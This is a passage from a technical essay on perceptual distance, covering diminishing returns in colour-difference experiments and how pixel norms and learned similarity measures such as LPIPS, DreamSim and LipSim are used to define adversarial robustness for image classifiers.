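Each interval contains the same number of JNDs in all three cases. But if the change in the mean determines how large a difference looks, the second interval looks as large as the first in one case, 1.4 times as large in another and twice as large in the third. Within each row, the two changes add up to the change from 100 to 400. Counting JNDs, as Fechner did, can therefore give the wrong sizes for differences even when those differences are additive.

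The same ambiguity affects the map of colour thresholds. Hong and colleagues attribute the variation in thresholds to noise, but they point out that constant noise combined with a nonlinear encoding of colour could also explain it. Under either interpretation, their map predicts which colours people can tell apart, but using it to predict how different two colours look requires another assumption.

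### Diminishing returns

If B lies on the shortest path from A to C in a Riemannian space, then dist(A, C) = dist(A, B) + dist(B, C). This additivity is a more basic requirement than Fechner's count because it holds however the local distances are chosen. Colour scientists use the term "diminishing returns" for the finding that the difference between A and C looks smaller than the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C.

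*Proximity matters* (Brainard, 2022) describes a test that Roxana Bujack and colleagues published that year. They showed people three greys at a time and asked which of two differed more from the third. Some of the greys were close together and others far apart. The researchers compared two models. One placed the greys along a line, spaced to fit people's answers, and added the distances between them. The other also passed each distance through a curve before predicting the answer. The second model predicted new answers substantially better, and its curve flattened out, so a large difference counted for less than the sum of the smaller differences within it.

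Other lightness data show a similar pattern. *Maximum likelihood estimation of difference scaling functions for suprathreshold judgments* (Teti, Turton and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed another group's experiment, in which people judged grey patches within more complex images. The experiment had five viewing conditions, with about 3,600 answers in each. Adding the curve raised predictive accuracy by about 19 percentage points overall, to slightly above 70%. The curve flattened strongly in two conditions but only slightly in the plain one, so the amount of flattening may depend on the surroundings.

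In *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space*, Stark, Turton and Bujack (2025) looked for the effect in other parts of colour space. They chose two lines of constant lightness, one from green to pink and the other from blue to orange. The 755 participants each completed 60 trials, which gave about 120 answers for every set of three colours. The researchers calculated colour differences with ΔE2000, the current standard formula.

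In one set on the green–pink line, the outer colours differed from the middle one by 2.15 and 4.29 units, and in another by 12.59 and 14.66. The gap between the two differences is about 2.1 units in both sets, so if distances add up and the noise is constant, people should identify the larger difference equally often in each. Across all the sets, accuracy fell as the average difference grew. The coefficients for this effect differ between the paper's text and its tables, but all are negative and significant.

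Errors in the formula might explain some of the fall, so Stark and colleagues also fitted the spacing of the colours to the answers. Adding the flattening curve still improved the predictions on both lines. A curve fitted to one line predicted answers on the other less well, and they conclude that the strength of diminishing returns varies across colour space. If so, no single correction for the size of a difference will turn a Riemannian distance into a perceptual one.

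### Other explanations of the triad results

The rejection of Riemannian distance depends on B lying on the shortest path. If B lies off that path, the triangle inequality allows the two smaller distances to add up to more than the large one. Suppose greys formed a quarter circle with a radius of 1 in Euclidean space. The ends would be 1.41 apart, while the grey halfway along would be 0.77 from each end, and those two distances add up to 1.53. An experimenter who mistook the quarter circle for the shortest path would find diminishing returns even though the space is Euclidean.

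Brainard finds it intuitively appealing that the greys form a shortest path, since it would be surprising if the shortest route between two greys went through a colour and back. But he notes that nobody had shown this experimentally. For the coloured lines, Stark and colleagues chose places where the shortest paths under ΔE2000 were nearly straight and agreed with earlier measurements of constant hue. Their choice is therefore reasonable, but it relies on a formula for local distances and on paths that stay at one lightness.

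Combining answers from many people could make the results look non-Riemannian even if each person's distances were Riemannian, a possibility Brainard also raises. Suppose observers see three greys and choose whether the darker or the lighter one differs more from the middle one. In one set, the darker grey differs by 2 and the lighter by 4. In another, the differences are 14 and 16. Half of the observers perceive differences on the lighter side as 10% larger and those on the darker side as 10% smaller, while the other half do the opposite. In the first set, the first group compares 1.8 with 4.4 and the second compares 2.2 with 3.6, so everyone chooses the lighter grey. In the second set, the first group compares 12.6 with 17.6 and still chooses the lighter grey, but the second group compares 15.4 with 14.4 and chooses the darker one. The pooled accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, although each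 person's distances add up exactly.

Uncalibrated screens could create the same disagreement. *Toward the validation of crowdsourced experiments for lightness perception*, a 2024 paper by several of the same researchers, repeated the grey experiment in person and again found diminishing returns, which makes differences between screens an unlikely explanation. But the analysis predicted each participant's answers from a model fitted to the other participants' answers, so it does not show whether each person's own distances add up.

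The flattening curve never changes which of two distances is larger, so the additive and flattened models can predict the same majority choice for every set of colours. They differ only in how reliably people should make that choice, and reliability also depends on noise. This more general problem also affected the corner test.

The next table compares three imaginary observers on the same two sets of greys. For the second observer, the noise in each judged difference is 20% of its size.

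| Observer | Correct for 2 and 4 | Correct for 14 and 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Distances add up, constant noise | 92% | 92% |
| Distances add up, noise grows with distance | 99% | 68% |
| Logarithm of distance, constant noise | 99% | 68% |

Perceived distances add up for the second observer but not for the third, yet their scores are the same to the nearest percentage point. The ambiguity between noise and encoding therefore affects judgments of differences as well as judgments of single stimuli. The models in these experiments assume constant noise, so a fall in accuracy appears in them as a flattening of perceived distance.

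Hong and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the variability of people's similarity judgments does not necessarily grow with distance. That finding counts somewhat against the second observer, but it comes from a different experiment. The triad results are good evidence that perceived differences do not behave like sums of JNDs with constant noise, but weaker evidence that no Riemannian distance can describe them.

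### A metric in which steps do not add up

Even if the usual interpretation is correct, diminishing returns do not rule out a metric. Under the distance √|x − y| from the earlier example, neighbouring points in the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 are 1 apart, so the four steps add up to 4, but the distance from 0 to 4 is only √4 = 2.

This distance, √|x − y|, is a metric. It is zero only between identical points, and it is symmetric. For the triangle inequality, let a = |x − y| and b = |y − z|. The ordinary distance |x − z| is at most a + b, so its square root is at most √(a + b). And √(a + b) is at most √a + √b, because (√a + √b)² = a + b + 2√(ab) ≥ a + b.

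The topology also stays the same. A point lies within √r of x under the new distance exactly when it lies within r of x under the ordinary one, so both distances have the same balls, with different radii, and therefore the same open sets.

But the new distance isn't Riemannian, because it isn't the length of any path. Dividing the line from 0 to 4 into 4 equal steps gives a total of 4, and dividing it into 400 gives 400 × √0.01 = 40. The total grows without limit as the steps get smaller, while the distance from 0 to 4 remains 2. In a Riemannian space, a shortest path from 0 to 4 would also have to pass through a halfway point, at distance 1 from both ends. No such point exists here, because the only points at distance 1 from 0 are −1 and 1, and neither is at distance 1 from 4.

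The square root is an extreme case, since it makes every path infinitely long. A gentler function can leave small distances almost unchanged. For example, if d is the Riemannian distance in JNDs, the perceived distance could be 10d/(10 + d). One JND then becomes 0.91, ten become 5 and twenty become 6.7. The threshold contours around each colour would still be ellipses, and adding very small steps along the shortest path would still give d, but large differences would look smaller than that sum. A locally Euclidean map of thresholds is therefore compatible with diminishing returns.

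More generally, distances still satisfy the triangle inequality after being transformed by any curve that starts at zero, keeps rising and never becomes steeper. In a news release from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Bujack suggests that the true geometry might be the usual one with a function that shortens long distances, though she says her team could not yet prove it. Molchanov (2025), in *Riemannian Inhomogeneity and Anisotropy of Perceptual Color Space*, accepts that colour space may be globally non-Riemannian but still uses Riemannian methods to study how it varies locally.

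The triangle inequality can fail if the flattening is stronger in some regions or directions than in others. Suppose A and B are 5 apart, B and C are 5 apart, and A and C are 8 apart in the original distance. If perceived distance is the square root of the original distance for the first two pairs, each is 2.24 apart, which adds up to 4.47. If the third pair lies in a direction with much weaker flattening, where an original distance d is perceived as d^0.9, A and C are 6.5 apart, which is more than 4.47 and violates the inequality. The green–pink and blue–orange curves therefore don't establish whether one metric can describe both lines and all the colours between them. The researchers compared colours only along each line, so their data contain no triangles that could test this.

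### Tests of the geodesic hypothesis

The hypothesis that perceived difference equals the number of JNDs along the shortest path is still untested in its full form. Hong and colleagues have the thresholds needed to calculate shortest paths within one plane, but they have not yet compared their lengths with judgments of large differences. They would consider even that comparison provisional, because the shortest path between two colours of equal luminance might pass through lighter or darker colours. Their simulations and preliminary data suggest that they can extend the map to all three dimensions of the colours their display can show.

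A direct test would measure thresholds and large differences in the same people, under the same conditions, and analyse each person separately. Observers would also need to do more than judge which difference is larger. For example, they could adjust a colour along a shortest path from A to C until its difference from A looked half as large as the difference between A and C. Measured in JNDs, the chosen colour should be halfway along the path if distances add up, but a quarter of the way along under the square-root rule. Such judgments depend on how people understand "half as large", so the result would need confirmation with other tasks.

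The answer may also depend on the background. Thresholds in the plane are smallest near the colour to which the eye has adapted, so a different adapting colour could change the shortest paths. In 1974, Howard Resnikoff derived two Riemannian metrics by assuming, among other things, that distances stay the same when the background changes. *Geometry of color perception. Part 1* (Provenzi, 2020) shows that both metrics are incompatible with the crispening effect, in which two colours look more different when they resemble their background. A Riemannian model could still use a separate metric for each background, but it would need new measurements or a rule for predicting how the metric changes.

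*The origin of color categories* (2024) raises the possibility that no colour space can have equal spacing for both small and large differences across many tasks, because the brain may not use colour in a way that fits such a space. Testing the same observers on several tasks would show whether one measure of distance fits all the tasks or different tasks need different measures.

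## What norm-based and learned distances assume in adversarial robustness

A classifier is robust at an image x with radius ε if it gives the same label to every image x′ in the ball dist(x, x′) ≤ ε. Its robust accuracy is the share of test images for which it gives the correct label throughout the ball. Nobody can check every image in a ball, so researchers run strong attacks and measure the share of test images on which all of them fail. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where these failed. For some classifiers, a proof also gives a lower bound, called the certified accuracy.

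The definition makes two assumptions about perception:

- The ball contains only images that people treat like x. Otherwise, a robust classifier has to ignore changes that matter.
- The ball contains all the images that people treat like x. Otherwise, a classifier can count as robust and still change its label after an alteration that nobody notices.

"Treat like x" can mean that people cannot tell the images apart or that people give both the same label. The second meaning is much broader, since people can see a scratch on a photograph of a cat and still label the photograph "cat". Researchers mostly care about labels, and they keep ε small in the hope that changes nobody notices will not affect the label.

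Pixel norms are still the usual distance in adversarial robustness research. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measure robustness on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8 levels on the 255-level scale, which they call the most common choice. Papers on norm-bounded attacks also continue to appear, such as *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026).

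### A fixed radius under Weber's law

Under Weber's law, a fixed radius can break both assumptions. With w = 1.1, an observer cannot distinguish 100 from any intensity between 90.9 and 110. A ball of radius 10 around 100 runs from 90 to 110, so it includes all of these intensities and only a narrow strip of noticeable changes, from 90 to 90.9.

Around 1,000, the indiscriminable range runs from 909.1 to 1,100. The same ball runs from 990 to 1,010 and covers only about a tenth of that range. A classifier could give 1,000 and 1,015 different labels and still count as robust at 1,000, although the observer cannot tell the two apart.

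A radius of 100 would cover the whole range around 1,000. But around 100, it would include everything from 0 to 200, and the observer can distinguish more than 90% of those intensities from 100.

Letting the radius depend on the image would nearly solve the problem for a single intensity, but not for a picture with dark and bright parts. Suppose one pixel has an intensity of 100 and another 1,000, and the observer judges each separately. If changes of up to 100 to the bright pixel are invisible, an ℓ∞ ball that contains them all must also allow the dark pixel to change by up to 100, which could double its intensity.

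The logarithmic distance solves both problems, since a single cut-off of log 1.1 works at every intensity. For the two pixels, the same cut-off can be applied to the larger of the two logarithmic differences. The example is therefore an argument against measuring changes in raw intensity, not against using a metric. It also overstates the problem for ordinary image files, which already store brightness on a compressed scale.

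### Testing pixel norms on people

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) notes that earlier work had already cast doubt on the second assumption, because images can look alike without being close by such a norm. In an extreme case, shifting a pattern of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel reverses every pixel. This is the largest possible ℓ∞ change, but the pattern looks much the same.

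Their own experiment concerned the first assumption and tested the ℓ0 measure (the number of changed values), ℓ2 and ℓ∞ on thumbnails from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. People sometimes put two altered versions of a thumbnail into different categories even though both were equally far from the original. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) say in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that the experiment showed ℓ∞ changes of 25 levels can reliably mislead people about CIFAR-10 pictures.

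In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) point out that people notice a change long before it alters the category, so they measured just-noticeable differences instead. They used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each with 268,203 colour values (three per pixel). They prepared ten patterns of change for each photograph, two of them computed by standard attacks. Participants pressed a key to strengthen the pattern step by step and stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different from the original. They could go back to the original. Of 68 people recruited online, 42 passed all four attention checks.

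If a norm matched perception, the pictures at which people stopped would all be about the same distance from the original in that norm. The table shows four patterns for the cat. The ℓ∞ column gives the median change, in levels, at which people stopped. The other two columns are calculated from it, since changing s values by a levels each gives an ℓp distance of a · s^(1/p).

| Pattern | Values changed | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ3 |
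|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small central rectangle | 288 | 35 | 594 | 231 |
| Large central rectangle | 30,603 | 12 | 2,099 | 375 |
| Scattered red values | 288 | 62 | 1,052 | 409 |
| Red values around the eyes | 288 | 37 | 628 | 244 |

None of the three columns is constant. The largest entry is about 5 times the smallest for ℓ∞, 3.5 times for ℓ2 and 1.8 times for ℓ3. This agrees with the full results, where ℓ3 fitted best of all the measures tested but still left a lot of variation.

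The last two rows rule out every other p. Both patterns change 288 values, so the two distances are in the ratio 62 to 37 for any p. The difference was highly significant. People apparently notice smaller changes around the eyes. Each participant decided what "just noticeable" meant, but the same people judged both patterns, so general caution or carelessness would not explain the difference.

As with the logarithm, a different metric could fit the result. A distance that multiplied changes around the eyes by about 1.7 before combining them would treat the two patterns equally. But it would have to locate the eyes, which no formula applied to pixels one by one can do.

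The experiment also gives a rough idea of how large a visible change is. On the panda picture, the median participant noticed the pattern from one standard attack at a total change of 1,068,581 levels, or about 4 levels per colour value. That is half the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8 levels. The two figures are not directly comparable, because CIFAR-10 pictures are far smaller and a person who sees only the altered picture has a harder task. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that a budget of 8 levels allows only invisible changes.

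### Robust classifiers that miss visible changes

A ball that is too large can include changes that alter what people see in an image, as well as changes they merely notice. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a classifier for MNIST digits that its developers had certified as at least 87% accurate under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. They altered digits within that limit so that people would read them differently. An automated method altered 100 digits, guided by the closest example of a different digit after small rotations and shifts, and one of the researchers altered 50 by hand.

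Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. For 37% of the automated alterations and 88% of the handmade ones, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. The classifier kept the original label for 96% of the automated alterations, roughly as its certificate guaranteed, but it agreed with people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the classifier would keep the original label even when the alteration had turned the digit into another one and made that label wrong.

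Training for robustness made this problem worse. When automated ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 altered the label people gave an image, an ordinary network agreed with the new label in 33% of cases, while a network trained to resist changes of that size agreed in none.

These budgets are about 10 to 13 times the usual one for CIFAR-10, which is about 0.03 on the same scale. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had trained networks to resist large changes. They argue that the problem would appear elsewhere as robustness improved, and illustrate it with a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the picture by an ℓ2 distance of 19. They judge random noise of the same size to be imperceptible, but any ℓ2 ball around the photograph that includes all such noise also includes the pineapple picture.

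They call a distance aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with a different label. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had one could label a new image by copying the label of its nearest labelled example.

An aligned distance always exists, but computing one is difficult. For example, let the distance be 0 from an image to itself, 1 between different images with the same label, and 2 between images with different labels. This is a metric for the same reason as the earlier 0–1–2 metric.

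Alignment is also the wrong test for a model of perceptual similarity. Suppose people call intensities below 150 "dim" and all others "bright". An aligned distance must place 149 closer to 100 than to 151, although the observer with w = 1.1 can easily tell 149 from 100 and cannot tell it from 151. The logarithmic distance fails this test even though it describes which intensities the observer can tell apart. No distance can match both labels and appearance near the boundary between two categories.

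### Distances learned from human judgments

Learned distances compare what a neural network computes from two images rather than their pixels. The most widely used is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. It passes both images through a network trained to classify photographs and computes a weighted sum of the squared differences between the network's internal responses, or features, at several layers. The weights come from people's judgments about which of two distorted pictures was closer to an original.

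DreamSim, from 2023, joins the features of three larger networks into one vector per image. Its distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two images' vectors, so vectors that point the same way are at distance 0. Its developers tuned it on people's judgments of which of two pictures was more similar to a third. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) reports that DreamSim agreed with people on 96% of such judgments.

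Researchers call these measures "perceptual metrics", but most of them do not satisfy the metric axioms. LPIPS uses squared differences, which violate the triangle inequality, as (x − y)² did earlier. DreamSim uses cosine distance, which also violates it. If three feature vectors point at 0°, 45° and 90°, each neighbouring pair is 1 − cos 45° ≈ 0.29 apart, but the outer two are 1 apart, more than 0.29 + 0.29.

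All the distances in the table below are symmetric.

| Distance | Zero only for identical images? | Triangle inequality? |
|---|---|---|
| ℓp norm with p ≥ 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Same formula with p between 0 and 1 | Yes | No |
| LPIPS (squared feature differences) | Not guaranteed | No |
| Square root of LPIPS | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| DreamSim and LipSim (1 − cosine) | Not guaranteed | No |

The square root of 1 minus the cosine also obeys the triangle inequality, because it is proportional to the straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1. Omitting the square root doesn't change a perturbation set if the cut-off is squared too, but it can matter in proofs. The *LipSim* paper describes an earlier method of certifying such measures that required the triangle inequality and became very imprecise when it had to use an approximation instead.

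If two different images produce the same features, their distance is zero, so even the square roots are guaranteed only to be pseudometrics.

In 2020, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues used LPIPS to define robustness. Their neural perceptual threat model replaces the ℓp ball with the set of all images within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. They aimed to cover many kinds of attack at once, including slight warping of the image, which can produce a large ℓp distance. Ghildyal and Liu (2023) report in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* that Laidlaw's team found evidence that ℓp-bounded and spatial attacks fall almost entirely within this set. Classifiers trained against it also resisted kinds of attack not used in their training.

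### Attacks on the distance itself

Learned distances use features from neural networks, which tiny changes to an image can disrupt. Ghildyal and Liu collected 12,227 cases in which people unanimously judged one of two distorted pictures to be closer to an original. They then altered the preferred picture slightly until a measure ranked it as the more distant one. Every measure they tested was vulnerable, including older ones that use no neural network. Alterations designed to fool LPIPS could also fool other measures.

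In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) searched for small changes that maximised LPIPS. With ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.05, nearly all their test photographs ended up at an LPIPS distance of more than 0.5 from the originals. Laidlaw's results suggest that people can see a difference at that distance. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe the changes as nearly imperceptible, but 0.05 is about 13 levels, three times the average change at which Sen's median participant noticed a different attack pattern on the panda. Some of the large LPIPS values may therefore reflect differences that people can see.

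The evidence against DreamSim is stronger because the changes were much smaller. In the *LipSim* experiments, its agreement with people fell from 96% to 46% after ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, and to below 1% when the limit was 2.0. Guessing would give 50%, so the larger changes reversed almost every judgment. An ℓ2 change of 2.0, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 picture with three colour values per pixel, alters each value by only 1.3 levels on the 0–255 scale.

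These failures violate the second assumption. An alteration that nobody notices can lie outside the ball because the distance greatly overstates how visible it is. Training a classifier to keep its label within the ball doesn't expose it to such alterations, and a test limited to the ball doesn't include them.

One response is to train the distance on altered pictures, as R-LPIPS does, with a moderate improvement. For one group of distortions, an attack with a budget of 8 levels reduced LPIPS's agreement with people from 84% to 70%, and R-LPIPS's from 83% to 75%.

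The same paper also attacks Laidlaw's classifiers, limiting the changes with R-LPIPS instead of LPIPS. With the limit set to 0.5 for both, one classifier's accuracy under the stronger type of attack fell from 9.8% with LPIPS to 0.2% with R-LPIPS. The paper concludes that the new attacks break the defence. But R-LPIPS gave much smaller values than LPIPS to the same altered pictures, so an R-LPIPS limit of 0.5 probably allows larger changes than the same LPIPS limit. A fair comparison would set the two limits so that people found the changes equally hard to see.

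LipSim comes with a guarantee. Its network is 1-Lipschitz, which means that changing the input by some ℓ2 distance never moves the features by more than that distance. Every feature vector has length 1, so the distance from x to any other image z is 1 minus the dot product f(x) · f(z), where f(x) stands for the features of x. If x changes by δ, the distance changes by

|(f(x + δ) − f(x)) · f(z)| ≤ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂.

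A similar argument certifies which of two pictures is closer to a reference picture. Suppose the reference is 0.30 from one and 0.36 from the other, and the two pictures' features are 0.3 apart. Then an ℓ2 change to the reference smaller than (0.36 − 0.30)/0.3 = 0.2 cannot reverse the ranking.

LipSim still agreed with people on 72% of judgments under attacks of size 2.0, which defeated DreamSim. On unaltered pictures, however, it agreed with people less often than DreamSim did, on between 80% and 86% of judgments depending on the version. Its proven (certified) scores are also much lower than its measured ones. One version, which agreed with people on 83% of judgments for unaltered pictures, has a certified score of 66% for changes of up to 0.14 and 23% for changes of up to 0.42.

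The certificate uses ℓ2, the kind of pixel norm that learned distances were supposed to replace. ℓ2 is still useful here because a sufficiently small ℓ2 change is invisible whatever its pattern, so any good perceptual distance should give it a small value. But the certificate does not prevent two pictures that look completely different from being close under the learned distance.

### Metamers and local sensitivity

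Pictures that look different but lie close together would violate the first assumption. Jenelle Feather and colleagues studied an extreme case in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). Model metamers are different inputs that produce the same responses at some stage of a model, just as different lights can produce the same responses in the eye's cones. As the title indicates, networks and people differ in which inputs they treat as equivalent.

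A distance computed from that stage's responses is zero between two metamers, so a ball of any radius around one contains the other. If people can tell the two apart, the distance has to use different features, because no cut-off can separate them.

*Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz et al., 2025) compares models by their sensitivity to very small changes in an image. It assumes that a model's responses to each image are noisy, and defines sensitivity by how well an ideal observer could detect a change from those responses. If the noise is independent, with a constant standard deviation of 1, the sensitivity is the length of the shift in the average responses, which is the d′ of signal detection theory.

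This gives each model a rule for the length of small steps at every image, as in the Riemannian models of colour. Distortions that are equally easy to detect form an ellipsoid around the image, whereas under the ℓ2 norm they would form a sphere of the same size everywhere. Such a rule could account for changes around the cat's eyes being easier to see. Strictly, it allows some changes to have zero length, since a model may not respond to them at all.

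Photographs can be distorted in far too many ways to measure a threshold for each. Feather and colleagues therefore compute the two distortions on which a set of models disagree most. If a model is four times as sensitive to the first as to the second, it predicts that people will need four times as much of the second to notice it. Researchers can then drop any model whose prediction is badly wrong and repeat the procedure with the rest.

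They tried this with four simple models of early vision. When they scaled the two distortions to be equally detectable according to one model, the first was obvious and the second invisible. Another model made the opposite error. The other two models' predictions were closer to what people see. The researchers based these comparisons on their own impressions of example pictures and left measuring human thresholds to future work.

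The method also distinguished networks trained to resist adversarial examples from ordinary ones. Most layers of the ordinary networks were more sensitive to a distortion that looked like unstructured noise, while most layers of the robust networks were more sensitive to smooth changes of colour and shading around edges. Robust training changes the local distances within a network, which helps to explain why a distance built on its features behaves differently. Researchers have yet to measure whether the new distances are closer to human ones at threshold.

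### The dimension of a network's categories

Salvatore and colleagues look at whole categories instead of small neighbourhoods. They define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class such as "cat" as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence. They sample it by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network's confidence in the class exceeds 90%.

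One of their measures of dimension, the participation ratio, counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along perpendicular directions, the ratio equals (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …). Three equal variances give 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2.

CIFAR-10 pictures each have 3,072 colour values. The participation ratio was about 10 for real pictures of one class and about 3,000 for inputs that an ordinary network confidently assigned to that class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower ratios, but even the most robust had ratios of about 250. Most of the sampled inputs looked like noise to people. Only a few classes in the most robust networks, with unusually low ratios, produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

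Salvatore and colleagues propose that adversarial examples arise because the inputs that a network calls "cat" spread through almost the whole space of images, so every picture of a dog lies close to one of them. They conclude that networks cannot become robust until the dimension of their categories approaches that of human categories.

The noise-like samples are good evidence that the networks accept images that no person would. The dimensions are harder to interpret, because random noise also has a participation ratio close to 3,072, given enough samples. If a network becomes confident after a small adjustment to the starting noise, the samples stay close to that noise and keep its high ratio. The link between a high dimension and a short distance to the category is therefore partly a result of the sampling method.

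The comparison with people is also uneven, because it represents the human side with collections of real photographs rather than all the images that people would confidently call a cat. The full set would include cats with visible speckles, odd colours or added noise, so it would vary in many more directions. Estimating the figure for people would require showing them altered and artificial images as well.

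"Manifold" has a looser meaning here than in Kamberov's claim that perceptual topologies are rarely manifolds. A network's confidence varies continuously with its input, so an image above the 90% limit stays above it under small enough changes in any direction. Every set of such images therefore has topological dimension 3,072 wherever it lies inside the range of possible pixel values, for both robust and ordinary networks. The participation ratio describes how widely the samples spread, so these results neither support nor contradict that claim.

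## Defining robustness by indiscriminability instead of distance

A definition of robustness needs only a perturbation set U(x) for each input x, not a distance. This set contains the altered inputs on which the classifier must keep the label of x. An ℓp ball is one choice of U(x), and the phenomenal neighbourhood d(x) is another.

### Perturbation sets and nearness relations

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, count a classifier h as wrong on an input x with true label y if it mislabels any member of U(x). The robust risk is the probability of such an error on a randomly drawn input:

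R(h) = P(h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x)).

The definition requires only that U(x) is never empty. The sets can differ in size and shape and need not be symmetric, so the definition could accommodate order effects like those in the Morse code data.

In *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) express the same idea as a nearness relation, the set of pairs (x, y) for which an attacker may replace x with y. A tolerance relation is a special case. They turn each classifier into a "corrupted" one, which outputs "always wrong" wherever the original assigns both labels within an input's neighbourhood. For example, if a classifier labels intensities below 150 "dim" and all others "bright", then with w = 1.1 its corrupted version outputs "dim" up to 136.4, "bright" from 165 upwards and "always wrong" in between. The ordinary error rate of the corrupted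 classifier equals the robust risk of the original, so standard methods of learning theory apply.

Those methods estimate how many labelled examples a learner needs. This number depends on the VC dimension of the available classifiers, which is the size of the largest set of inputs they can label in every possible combination. Classifiers that label every intensity above some threshold "bright" and the rest "dim" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single intensity either label, but none of them can label 100 bright and 200 dim.

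Cullina and colleagues define an adversarial VC dimension, which counts combinations of right and wrong answers from the corrupted classifiers, and prove that a finite value is enough for learning. It equals the ordinary VC dimension for classifiers with a flat boundary, such as a straight line in a plane, when the perturbation sets are ℓp balls, but it can be arbitrarily larger or smaller for other classifiers.

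Montasser and colleagues construct a case where it is much larger. A small version has three inputs, far apart, whose true label is "+". Each of the eight subsets of these inputs has its own classifier, which wrongly outputs "−" at a single point near each input in the subset and "+" everywhere else. No two classifiers share a wrong point, so the VC dimension is at most 1, but the robust errors on the three inputs occur in all eight combinations. Using larger versions of this construction, they prove that a learner that must choose from the available class sometimes cannot reliably find a robust classifier.

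A learner that may combine classifiers can avoid the problem. In the small example, a majority vote of any three different classifiers is right everywhere, because at most one of them is wrong at any point. Montasser and colleagues prove that such "improper" learning works for every class with a finite VC dimension and every choice of perturbation sets. With enough examples, the learner's robust risk comes as close as desired to that of the best classifier in the class. The perturbation sets in their negative example are balls of a metric, so improper learning can be necessary even when a metric defines the perturbations.

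Their guarantee sometimes requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the VC dimension. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) reduces this to linear growth. The method trains classifiers on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. If some classifier in the class has zero robust risk, the vote's risk after n examples is at most proportional to d/n, where d is the VC dimension, plus a small term for the desired confidence.

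This result also improves on earlier bounds that assumed metric balls and compared the learner with classifiers robust on slightly larger balls. Unlike them, the new bound does not grow with the number of input dimensions. In this setting, assuming a metric no longer lowers the best known bound on the number of examples needed. A metric may still help with computation, because each training step must find a classifier with the fewest robust errors on its sample, which requires searching the perturbation sets. Practical training methods only do this search approximately.

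### What a radius adds

A metric lets a guarantee for one input carry over to its neighbours. Suppose a classifier provably keeps its label within a logarithmic distance of log 1.1 ≈ 0.095 from intensity 100. The intensity 104 is about 0.039 away, so by the triangle inequality the classifier also keeps its label within 0.056 of 104. If perturbation sets are arbitrary, the sets of two neighbouring inputs might share only those two inputs, and a proof for one set would then cover only those two members of the other.

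Certification methods also rely on a known form of perturbation. LipSim's guarantee limits how far features can move per unit of ℓ2 change. Randomised smoothing, another common method, classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent label. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) notes that the noise has to suit the perturbation set, with Gaussian noise for ℓ2 balls, for example. A list of indiscriminable pairs alone provides neither a limit on how far features can move nor a suitable kind of noise.

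Grading robustness does not require a metric. Cullina and colleagues order attackers by inclusion, so an attacker who can make every replacement that another can make is at least as strong. Detection criteria produce such an order, because every pair that is indiscriminable at 63% correct is also indiscriminable at 75%. Suppose a classifier changes its label at 105. The observer with k = 0.1 detects the step from 100 to 105 on 63% of trials, so the label at 100 survives every increase that this observer detects less often. This detection rate could replace the radius in a report on robustness, although someone would have to measure or predict it for each kind of change.

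### Comparing a classifier's features with an observer's

*A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, by Beilun Wang, Ji Gao and Yanjun Qi, still defines robustness using distances, but uses one for the classifier and another for a human "oracle". The classifier and the oracle each extract features from an input and then choose a label. Two inputs form an adversarial pair if they are less than a threshold δ₂ apart in the oracle's features and the oracle gives them the same label but the classifier gives them different ones. The main theorem is that a classifier is robust if and only if its topology is finer than the oracle's.

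One topology is finer than another if it contains all of the other's open sets. Wang and colleagues write a different condition with fixed thresholds, requiring that any two inputs less than δ₂ apart for the oracle be less than δ₁ apart for the classifier. The distances |log x − log y| and |x − y| generate the same topology on positive intensities, so each topology counts as finer than the other. But if the oracle uses the logarithmic distance with δ₂ = log 1.1 and the classifier uses the ordinary one with δ₁ = 10, the intensities 1,000 and 1,050 are close for the oracle and far apart for the classifier. Robustness depends on the fixed-threshold condition, which the topologies don't determine.

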